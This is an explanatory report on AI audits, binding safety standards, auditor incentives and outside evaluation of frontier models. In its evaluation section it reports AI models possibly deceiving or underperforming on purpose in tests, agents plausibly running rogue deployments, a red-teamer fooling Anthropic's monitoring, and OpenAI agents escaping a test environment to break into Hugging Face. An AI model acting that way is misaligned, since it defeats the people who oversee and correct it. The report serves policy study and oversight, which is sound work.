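# Mandatory third-party audits and binding safety standards for AI: whether they can work and whether they are wanted

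## What audits and binding safety standards are, and what is in dispute

In a third-party audit of an AI developer, an independent body with access to non-public information examines the company and states its conclusion. A binding safety standard is a requirement on how a company builds, tests or releases AI, with a legal penalty for breaking it. The two usually come together, because auditors need something to audit against and governments that set standards need a way to check whether companies meet them. Since 2023, governments in the United States, the European Union and China have tried or proposed versions of both. People disagree about whether anyone can carry out and enforce such rules, and whether they would do more good than harm.

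### Frontier models and how laws pick them out

The main concern is frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The companies that train them are called frontier developers. A statute needs a more precise definition. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing these companies, defines a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. This definition matches what people worry about, but nobody can apply it to a model that does not exist yet, so a company cannot be sure in advance whether the law will cover it.

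Legislators have mostly used training compute instead: the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Several US laws and bills add a test of money, which keeps the heaviest duties on large companies. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison from a Washington think tank, gives these thresholds among others:

| Law or bill | Training compute | Money |
|---|---|---|
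| EU AI Act (heaviest duties) | 10^25 operations | None; regulators can also designate models below the line |
| California S.B. 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | 10^26 operations | At least $100 million of compute for the model |
| California S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act (both signed in 2025) | 10^26 operations | Developer's yearly revenue of at least $500 million |
| Michigan H.B. 4668 (pending) | None | Over $5 million of compute for the model, and over $100 million across the developer's models in 12 months |

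A compute threshold has practical advantages. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned after he vetoed S.B. 1047, a company can estimate compute before training starts, fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring it, and data centre operators may be able to check it. A compute threshold also affects few companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that only a few can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. The number of models covered depends heavily on where the threshold is set. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI was tracking three models above 10^26 operations and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26, according to CSIS. On those estimates, the European threshold of 10^25 covers about six times as many models as the American threshold of 10^26.

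Compute is an input to a model and only a loose measure of what the model can do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that frontier training compute doubles roughly every six months. At that pace it grows tenfold in about twenty months, so a fixed threshold that once covered only the leading models soon covers many that are well behind them. A threshold can also miss models with frontier capability. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways for a developer to reach that capability while staying under the threshold: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing components of other models, enlarging a model after training, or using much more compute at inference, when the model answers questions. None of the thresholds it surveys counts inference compute. Newsom gave a related reason for his veto, that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the ones the bill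 covered. Regulators also mostly have to trust the compute figures developers report, because the jurisdictions examined in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* have no independent technical means of checking them.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* concluded that compute, if legislators use it at all, may work best as an easy first filter for picking out companies to examine more closely. On that reading, a compute threshold determines which companies have to answer questions without establishing how dangerous their models are.

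### Why outsiders cannot judge safety from public information

Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing the model's abilities and the company's safety tests. Readers see the results but rarely the exact test conditions, and they cannot know whether the company softened or withheld a bad finding, as Brundage and colleagues point out. Some of the secrecy is legitimate, because a full account of how a model might help with a biological weapon would be useful to people who want to build one.

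Testing only the public product misses some models, because companies use some only internally and give others, with fewer guardrails, to selected customers. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic offered its Mythos model only to a limited set of vetted organisations because of its skill at finding software vulnerabilities. Brundage and colleagues also expect more capable systems to be more likely to give deceptive answers or underperform on purpose in tests, which would make their outward behaviour less reliable as evidence. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that transparency about foundation models, the large models on which other products build, declined in 2025 after improving the year before.

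Directors, senior managers and staff with limited visibility may also not know whether their own company follows its safety plan, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025).

### Three activities that go by the name of audit

In *Assessing AI*, a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, Bogen (2025) complains that people use "auditing", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably but expect different things from them. This section distinguishes three activities. A model evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. A compliance audit establishes whether a developer did what a law, or its own published plan, says. An adequacy assessment is a judgment of whether following the plan would reduce the risk enough.

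Larkfield, an invented developer, has published a frontier AI framework, which is a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. In it, Larkfield promises to test before each release whether the model gives real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Larkfield released four models last year.

Suppose an outside laboratory evaluates the fourth model. It asks two groups of volunteers to plan a harmless laboratory procedure that calls for similar skills. One group uses the model, the other uses only a search engine, and the group with the model does slightly better. The result is useful, but it covers only one model under one set of conditions. A different team that was better at getting answers from the model might have found a larger effect. The laboratory has learned nothing about the other three models, or about whether Larkfield ever ran its own test.

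A compliance auditor would start from Larkfield's records. She would compare test logs with release dates, interview staff, and find that Larkfield released three models after testing them but released the fourth, which a manager had classed as a minor update, nine days before its test finished. Examining the models themselves would not have revealed this. But she would report that the company kept its promise three times out of four even if the test were a quiz of fifty textbook questions, because judging the test's quality is not part of her job.

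Someone assessing adequacy judges whether Larkfield's plan is good enough. He might object that textbook questions don't test the practical troubleshooting that stops most amateurs, or that the promise covers release but not the theft of an unreleased model. He might also notice that Larkfield promised to run a test but never said what it would do about a bad result. He could make these objections without finding out whether Larkfield follows its plan, but he would need some view of how much risk is too much, which is only partly a technical matter.

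Real cases are less clear-cut than Larkfield's. Anthropic (2026) reported, in explaining a revision of its safety policy, that its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge. The company can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests are too weak to show that it is high. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they end. Audits also differ in how much the auditor takes on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues grade this on a four-step scale of AI Assurance Levels.

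### What makes a standard binding

Larkfield's promise is not legally binding, so the company can rewrite its framework the day before a release that would violate it. A law can bind the company by prescribing the test itself, or by requiring it to publish its own plan and punishing departures from it. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet California's S.B. 53 and other legal requirements, but says its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary.

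Rules also differ in what they regulate. A process rule requires Larkfield to take specific steps, such as running a bioweapons test before each release and keeping the results. A performance rule sets a result that the model must reach, such as refusing 99% of a fixed list of dangerous requests, and leaves the method to the company. An outcome rule applies to what happens in the world. For example, it might make Larkfield pay damages if someone uses its model in an attack. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) treats performance-based and outcomes-based regulation as the same thing. The two are better kept separate for rare catastrophes, because a regulator can check a refusal rate before a catastrophe but can count casualties only afterwards. Any of these rules can be exact or vague. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) gives "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" as a possible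 principle, but an auditor could do little with it until someone specified what it required.

Frontier AI laws have tended to regulate process. One reason, according to *Regulating Multifunctionality* (2025), is that general-purpose models do too many different things for any single prescriptive rule to fit, while performance standards and liability after the event both run into problems of monitoring and enforcement. The paper recommends management-based regulation, which requires a firm to study its own risks and write its own plan for handling them. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes Not Guardrails*, likewise think fixed guardrails are a poor match for such a changeable technology. The drawback of this flexibility is that the company sets its own standard, so an auditor checking compliance under such a law can hold Larkfield only to what its plan requires.

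### The ladder of intervention

Governments can replace a developer's judgment with an outsider's to varying degrees. The mildest step is disclosure. Larkfield must publish its framework and report certain incidents, and readers draw their own conclusions. California and New York stop there, requiring large developers to say whether they used outside assessment but not to use it. A law can also require a compliance audit, as Illinois did in 2026 with the first US audit mandate for frontier developers. Requiring an adequacy assessment is a bigger step, because Larkfield then no longer decides alone what counts as safe enough. The strictest step is licensing, or prior approval, which means the company needs permission to release a model.

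A higher rung on the ladder is not always stricter. A thorough audit would constrain Larkfield more than a licence that officials grant based on a weak test. American bills have tended to move down the ladder as they went through the legislatures. CSIS reports that early texts of New York's act required the use of outside evaluators and banned the deployment of high-risk models, but that neither provision survived.

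### The voluntary commitments and how well companies kept them

Supporters of mandatory audits and standards usually begin with companies' record on voluntary promises. In July 2023 seven developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the White House, which included outside testing, public reporting and protection of model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model). Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence from each company up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, at 13%. The average for protecting model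 weights was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no sufficient public document. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish proof, and companies have the most reason to keep quiet about security. The 17% is therefore weak evidence about how well they guard their weights, though it is strong evidence that outsiders could not determine this. The White House had created no mechanism to monitor the promises.

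The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, were more specific. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, in which the companies undertake to publish a safety framework by the next summit, to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below those thresholds. Four more companies signed later. By late 2025 twelve of the twenty had published a framework, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models. Six had published nothing of the kind, and IBM and Samsung had published documents that fell short of a framework. Two of the six, France's Mistral and China's Z.ai, still had no framework when the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) came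 out in July. The published frameworks also vary in quality. CSIS reports that SaferAI, a group that rates companies' risk management, gave the best of them 34%. Their quality matters more now that legislation uses them as a source and point of reference, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes.

The promises to stop have held up worst. Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In February 2026 the company replaced that commitment with more flexible ones, blaming ambiguous tests, slow governments, and safeguards that no company could build alone. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's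 *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided similar pledges. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) cautions that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that its reviewers largely share its worries, but in Anthropic's case the company's own announcement is sufficient evidence. The Seoul text allowed signatories to change their approach as the science developed if they publicly explained why.

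The commitments still had some effect. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to build the filters against bioweapons content that it has run since May 2025, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own. Anthropic also held back Mythos when no law required it to. But CSIS argues that no authority could have compelled that decision, and that another company might have decided otherwise.

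### The dispute

The case for making audits and standards mandatory is mainly about incentives. The company that decides whether a model is safe enough to release also profits from releasing it, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early to meet a launch date. If the company gets it wrong, much of the harm falls on people who had no part in the decision. Competition makes this worse, because even a well-meaning developer that spends an extra three months on safety loses ground to rivals that do not. Supporters argue that a rule covering all developers would remove that disadvantage.

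Opponents answer that the science is too immature to be the basis for law. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), which is sympathetic to outside assessment, concedes that it is still notoriously hard to build evaluations that measure what assessors want them to measure. Audits also take money and staff time, and a clean report based on a bad test may give the public too much confidence. Homewood and colleagues warn that reviews may be too expensive for smaller AI companies, because some of the costs are the same whatever the scope of the review. Rules that only incumbents can afford would protect them from competition. Mistral told Axios that it saw a danger in a handful of companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone else. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its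 public release. Critics of licensing fear that a government with a standing power of that sort could use it against companies it dislikes.

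## Auditors paid by the firms they audit: evidence from other industries

A law that requires audits has to settle who chooses the auditor and who pays. In most industries the company under audit does both, an arrangement known as the "auditee pays" model. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, knew of no market that worked differently. An auditor who depends on a company for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient this year, and a reputation for leniency may attract other clients.

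AI auditing has mostly inherited the practice of firms paying their own auditors. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), a proposal for grading auditors' independence, reports that in most third-party audits of algorithms, the auditee pays a separate organisation to do the audit. Brundage and colleagues report that the organisations assessing AI generally rely on a mix of philanthropy and payments from frontier developers. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of how the parts of AI systems work together, found that most lacked an external, independent auditor, though about two-thirds of the audits it covered were only concepts or proposals.

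Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence on whether other arrangements work better. The best evidence comes from an experiment on factories in western India.

### How plants in Gujarat bought their audits

The Indian state of Gujarat has required pollution audits since 1996. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), farmers went to court in 1995 over industrial waste in an irrigation canal, and the Gujarat High Court ordered audits of the more polluting plants in addition to the government's own inspections. Each plant hired and paid an audit firm. The firm's team visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a yearly report to the plant and the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

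The system had several safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certificates every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify an auditor who filed an inaccurate report. A plant that filed no report could lose its water and electricity.

Audit prices suggested that many auditors were not doing the work. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (then about $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. The regulator thought the reports too inaccurate to use and gave them little more than a formal review. Industry then asked the High Court to scrap the requirement, arguing that the regulator wasn't following up on the audits, but lost the case.

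### The four-part reform

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different audit system around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. Their sample was all 473 small and medium-sized plants there that qualified for the audits in the study. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system and left 240 under the old one for the audit years 2009 and 2010.

Plants under the reform could no longer choose their auditor. The researchers assigned one to each plant at random, and the plant could not refuse it or dismiss it for an unwelcome report. A central pool paid the auditor the same fee whatever it reported. The researchers set the fee at 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit. They had raised the money for the study, so the experiment did not test whether plants would accept a levy to fund the pool.

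The reform also introduced back-checks. Staff from independent engineering colleges visited unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks, measuring the same pollutants at the same places. Auditors knew how likely a check was but not which readings the colleges would check. In the second year the researchers also tied auditors' pay to their accuracy, judged against the back-checks. They paid the more accurate half 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

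The parts depend on one another. An auditor could collect a higher fee without measuring anything if nobody checked. Back-checks would help less if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still win business. Random assignment would not help much if the fee were too low to pay for the laboratory work.

### What auditors reported and what plants did

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system. Misreporting was clearest for particulate matter, the fine dust and soot in chimney gases. Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of readings were over the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59% were. The auditors' readings also bunched just below the limit, where a plant would pass without its readings looking suspiciously low.

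| | Old system | Reform |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| The same, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| All pollutants: how much more often auditors put a reading within the limit than back-checks did | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

The reform therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The study's strongest evidence that the incentives caused the misreporting comes from audit firms that worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. These firms reported higher pollution at plants under the reform than at plants under the old system, so the drop in false reports can't be explained only by the reform attracting more honest auditors.

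About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the reform, and J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports this as a 28% cut. Almost all of the fall was in water pollution. Because the cuts came from the dirtiest plants, the share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance.

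The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded it tenfold. The size of the average effect is less certain than its direction, because a few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of it. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks the effect by a third to a half, though Duflo and colleagues argue that those readings were genuine, since the plants had records of violations. They estimate the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefit at $7,300, but call these numbers far from definitive.

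The experiment tested the reform as a package, so it cannot show how much each part contributed. Two results only hint at the answer. Reported pollution at the reform plants jumped when pay for accuracy began. Auditors who had recently been back-checked also became more accurate at plants under the old system, which suggests that they feared another check.

Gujarat adopted only part of the package. It introduced random assignment and fixed fees in 2015, but 3ie found that it still had no on-site back-checks in 2019. India's national audit rules (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025) require random assignment and leave fees to later guidelines. Under the rules, an auditor's duties also include audits assigned by a project's owner, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in the rules could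 undermine the auditors' credibility.

### How much of this applies to AI

The experiment relied on an agreed way of measuring pollution. Auditors and back-checkers used the same equipment and standard procedures, and the law set a numerical limit. If an auditor reported 140 and the engineering college found 300, something had probably gone wrong with the audit. Frontier AI has no equivalent standard measurement. Two honest teams can get different results from the same model, so a different result on a back-check would not show that the first auditor had been lenient. Paying auditors for accuracy would also be risky, since they might earn the bonus by guessing what the second team would report.

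Back-checks are more promising for compliance audits. Suppose an auditor reports that Larkfield, the invented developer, finished its bioweapons test before each release. A second auditor with the same access could compare the same test logs with the same release dates, and the two auditors should agree. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an overseer could repeat whole audits this way. A judgment that Larkfield's safety plan is adequate would be much harder to check.

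Another difference is that only a few companies train frontier models, whereas the Gujarat study included 473 plants and, in the first year, 42 audit firms. So a similar trial in AI could not produce a meaningful estimate of whether a payment reform works. The plants were also similar enough that someone new to a plant could take its measurements in a day. Duflo and colleagues note that assignments of more than a year may be better where an auditor has to spend a lot of time learning a client's business, as in finance. Auditing an AI developer probably requires that much learning too.

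Gujarat's regulator also had a record of punishing violators, and had cut off utilities to about 10% of the plants in the year before the study. Pollution fell where the penalties were harshest, so more honest audits of AI developers might change little if no authority acted on them. The experiment is good evidence that auditors respond to who chooses, pays and checks them, but weaker evidence about how AI developers would respond to more truthful reports.

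### US financial audit after Enron

Financial auditing is closer to AI auditing in that auditors study confidential records of large, complicated companies and have to exercise judgment. It is also the best-known example of a government trying to fix auditors' incentives while still letting clients pay them.

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 in an accounting scandal. According to Brundage and colleagues, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from consulting for it. Andersen therefore had a strong financial reason to keep Enron as a client, and it was also auditing work it had helped design.

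Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act restricted the other services that auditors could sell to audit clients. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit corporation that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, told Congress that companies should also have to change auditors periodically. Congress did not adopt mandatory rotation, and companies continued to pay their auditors.

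The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and most others at least once every three years. It re-examines a selection of their audits and publishes the share with a serious deficiency, meaning that the auditor did not gather enough evidence to support its opinion. The latest reports came out in August 2026. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give these rates for the six largest firms:

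| Audit firm | 2023 inspections | 2024 inspections | 2025 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| Ernst & Young | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PricewaterhouseCoopers | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| BDO USA | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The first four are known as the Big Four, and their combined rate fell from 26% to 20% and then to 8%. The PCAOB chooses most audits for inspection because they look risky, and PCAOB (2026) cautions that a deficiency does not necessarily mean that the accounts are materially misstated, so the latest figure doesn't mean that 8% of company accounts are wrong. Progress since 2002 has not been steady. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* puts the Big Four's rate at 12% in 2020, before it more than doubled.

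The latest fall could mean that audits improved or that inspections became more lenient. Ernst & Young credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) is sceptical because, by its calculation, the earlier trend would have produced a rate of 14% to 17%, and because the PCAOB published a study explaining the previous year's improvement but none for this much larger one. The post acknowledges that its suspicion is speculative, since the law keeps the inspection process confidential.

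The suspicion comes partly from recent changes at the PCAOB. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff. As of September 2026 the PCAOB was still inspecting auditors and publishing reports, but its new board is likely to be less assertive, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog. Even if the inspections were entirely fair, outsiders now find it harder to tell whether a low rate is good news.

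### Boeing's certifiers and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American aircraft, but before two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, it let Boeing's employees do much of that work. Brundage and colleagues, who take their figures from earlier work, report that the FAA had delegated more and more until Boeing self-certified 96% of the plane's parts. In internal surveys, 39% of the employees who represented the FAA perceived "undue pressure" from management, and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. In 2020 Congress limited self-certification of safety-critical systems and strengthened whistleblower protections.

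These figures show how a formal duty to the public can conflict with having a manager at the company, but they do not show that delegation caused the crashes. Many employees could have felt pressure without it changing the decisions that mattered, and commercial aviation remained exceptionally safe overall while the FAA was delegating. The FAA also had a practical reason to delegate, because government agencies often struggle to match industry salaries and keep specialists. Brundage and colleagues warn that overseers without expertise of their own can become "rubber stamps". AI regulators face the same temptation to rely on developers' staff, who usually know the models best.

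### Remedies proposed for AI, and objections to them

With pooled funding, an auditor's income would no longer depend on the goodwill of the company it audits. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the money could come from an industry levy, a fund administered by a regulator, insurers, or business customers in high-stakes sectors. They don't choose among these sources, and they recommend more research. Illinois's 2026 audit mandate has its own rule on payment.

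Each funding source has a weakness. Whoever controls a pool gains influence over the auditors, and the cuts at the PCAOB show that a hostile administration can shrink an overseer's budget. Insurers have good reason to measure the losses they would have to cover, but Brundage and colleagues think that insurance suits everyday risks from using AI better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. Business customers cannot fund audits of a developer that has no products to sell them. With any pool, someone must also set the auditors' fee, and a fee set too low would encourage superficial audits. In Gujarat the researchers could work out the fee from standard charges for pollution samples, but AI auditing has no such price list.

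A public body could also assign auditors, which would stop companies from choosing a lenient one. But AI auditors are not interchangeable. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full time on assessing the safety of frontier AI, at organisations that often specialise in one kind of risk. Random assignment could leave experts on deceptive models judging a bioweapons test. Developers would also object to opening their most valuable secrets to a firm they had not been able to vet. The body could reduce both problems by drawing from a short list of auditors with the right skills and security clearance, and letting a developer reject one only for a documented conflict of interest. However, the list would have so few names that the draw would hardly be random.

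Mandatory rotation would limit how long an auditor can work for the same company. It gives auditors less reason to protect a long relationship, and a new auditor may notice what the old one missed. But in Gujarat, auditors misreported 29% of readings as compliant while a three-year limit was already in force. The limit didn't prevent this because an auditor who had to leave one plant could still use a reputation for leniency to win work at the next. Rotation also replaces auditors just as they have come to know the company.

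Cooling-off periods, which make people wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits, address personal loyalties and the hope of a future job. But they would also exclude some of the people who best understand frontier models. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent employees do narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor who has no direct stake in the company. Shares are a related problem, since many experts own them in AI companies and may not be able to sell them quickly if the company is private.

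Some professions also limit how much of an auditor's income may come from one client, often to 10% or 15%. An audit firm that worked only for frontier developers, all paying equal fees, would need at least seven of them to stay below 15% and at least eleven to stay below 10%. Few auditors could manage that, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or auditors that also have other kinds of business.

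They also propose an overseer modelled on the PCAOB, which would set standards for AI auditors, inspect their work and revoke the credentials of bad ones. California's scheme for approving AI auditors is a related approach. To make the overseer harder to capture, they suggest that several governments appoint its board, that its funding come from diverse sources, and that people from outside the AI and auditing industries have significant representation. Such a body could take years to create, and governments that disagree about AI might not agree on its members. It might also push auditors towards box-ticking, which PCAOB inspectors have repeatedly complained about in financial audits. Because there would be few AI audits, an overseer could inspect all of them, whereas the PCAOB checked 64 at each of the Big Four in 2025.

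Changing who pays AI auditors would still leave them dependent on developers for access. Developers currently decide which outsiders may test a model before release, so even an evaluator who takes no money from them may soften a finding to keep being invited. Pooled funding would therefore need to come with a legal right of access. Developers also control most of the evidence, and *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* argues that access to a model's internals is not enough if the company could have altered the records without detection. The paper also warns that if auditors use AI tools that run on the same underlying model as the system they are auditing, the tools and the system are likely to share blind spots.

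## What outside evaluators can establish about a frontier model today

Better incentives for auditors help only if honest auditors can find problems. With frontier models, that depends on what developers let them see and how good the available tests are. During 2026, a few evaluators gained much deeper access, but they struggled to keep their tests adequate as the models improved.

### Who evaluates frontier models, and on whose terms

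A few organisations do most of the outside evaluation that uses non-public information. METR measures how well models carry out long technical tasks by themselves and reviews developers' risk assessments. Apollo Research studies whether models deceive people or pursue aims their developers did not intend. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test models before release. AVERI, Miles Brundage's institute, works on how audits should be done and argues for their adoption.

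Outside evaluation involves two different jobs, as Buck of the safety group Redwood Research points out in a post on the forum LessWrong. One is to find new facts, for example by testing whether a model can write working attack code. The other is to judge whether the evidence supports a conclusion about risk. He suspects outsiders will find only a small share of the facts that matter, so an auditor will mostly be judging facts the company reported.

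Shortly before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR ran it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping to set an upper limit on the model's abilities (METR 2026). Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve, and it did too well for METR to find the limit without harder tasks. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

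As of December 2025, most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user, according to Brundage and colleagues. In a few collaborations, government institutes also saw internal documents and a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Developers negotiated confidential contracts one at a time, and they often updated their systems without letting evaluators re-examine them. Participation was voluntary and concentrated among a few companies, although the European Union's Code of Practice separately requires external evaluation.

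Some developers gave outside evaluators more access in early 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models and told it how their staff used them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model. With modest effort, the researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software, exposing a weakness that nobody could have found by testing Anthropic's public products. The monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes.

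Developers usually keep some control over what evaluators publish. In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claims about misaligned models, using only the company's internal risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

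OpenAI agreed to different terms that summer, after some of its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR staff and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment beyond free use of its models. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded the company's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat, and it could redact any non-public information except the basic terms of the engagement. But it invited the investigators back twice and supplied more data when they pointed out gaps.

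METR charged no fee, but it still felt pressure because it needed access. It admits that it worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected judgment calls during drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions.

### One review in detail

METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report illustrates what outsiders can learn from documents and correspondence. Anthropic argued there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR had to decide whether Anthropic's evidence and reasoning supported this.

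According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's case began with the claim that Opus 4.6 could not easily replace the company's entry-level researchers. Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, reasoning that a model that could not automate AI research presumably could not automate weapons research either. Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

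Anthropic gave a small METR team a private supplement containing an internal review of the report, some results from its monitoring for faster AI research, and the survey questions. The team could discuss this material with Anthropic's staff on Slack. METR also had documents from an earlier review and its own measurements of Opus 4.6.

The survey was weak evidence. It asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "<50% chance", so employees who put the chance at 1% and at 45% would have given the same answer. Five of the 16 participants first gave answers that implied more risk. Anthropic messaged those five directly to clarify their answers, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from its correspondence with Anthropic that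 one of the five had never directly answered the question, which readers of the public report had no way to discover.

METR also found a gap in the reasoning. Ruling out full automation did not rule out the danger, because AI could speed up research enormously while humans still chose its overall direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own tests and partly because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports of it automating any dangerous field. Based only on the evidence in the original report, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It expected Anthropic to correct the survey result, so it published one review of the report as it stood and another that anticipated the correction. METR (2026) recommends reading the first.

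METR's review did not cover the report's sections on chemical and biological weapons, and METR lacked the expertise to check whether AI research gives early warning for those fields. It saw only summaries of Anthropic's exchanges with the five employees, and it did not judge whether the company had good reason to keep its supporting evidence private. METR started on 6 March and published on 8 May. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

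### Deeper access and heavier redaction

Six months later, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test results, computing power, headcount and AI use.

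METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times under different analyses of the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models.

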